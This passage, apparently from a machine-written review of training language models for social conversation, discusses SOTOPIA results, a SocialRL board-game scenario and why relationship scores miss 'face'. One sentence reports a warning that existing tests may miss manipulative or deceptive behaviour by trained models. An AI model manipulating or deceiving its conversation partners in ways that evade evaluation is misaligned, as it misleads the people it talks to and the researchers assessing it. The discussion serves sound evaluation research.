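The choice of partner affects the results. With GPT-4o as the partner, Yu and colleagues' training raised the goal score from 5.91 to 7.39 in one set of tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose only from 6.54 to 6.71, and the average over all seven SOTOPIA scores fell slightly. Yu and colleagues list testing with people as future work, and warn that existing tests may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

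Even an accurate relationship score would not measure face. Wang and colleagues ask their judge how much more the partner likes the speaker at the end of the conversation than at the start. A pupil may well like a tutor who solves every problem for them and still come away feeling incapable of algebra. A tutor can also annoy a pupil by insisting that they finish the problem themselves, yet leave them feeling capable.

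*SocialRL* gives an example of the difference. Ethan has to get Benjamin to take quicker turns in a board game without offending him. Before training, the model playing Ethan says "Sure, take your time", and Benjamin sets himself a one-minute limit. After training, Benjamin happens to begin by inviting the others to time him if he stalls again, and Ethan proposes a timer for his next turn. They agree on ninety seconds. The judge gives Ethan 0 for his goal in the first conversation, because the solution came from Benjamin, and 1 in the second. The relationship score is +0.6 in both.

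Wang and colleagues call the agreed timer "face-saving", and it probably was, since Benjamin had asked for it. But in the first conversation, Benjamin noticed and fixed the problem without anyone mentioning it, which arguably protected his face better. Ethan earned no reward for giving him the chance to do so.

The person whose face is at stake could provide a better measure. In the emotional support conversations used in *DecoupledESC*, people rated the intensity of their distress before and after talking to the supporter. One person who was ashamed of procrastinating went from 3 to 1. Zhang and colleagues did not use these ratings as a reward. Doing so would give only one number per conversation, and researchers would still have to work out which utterances contributed to it.
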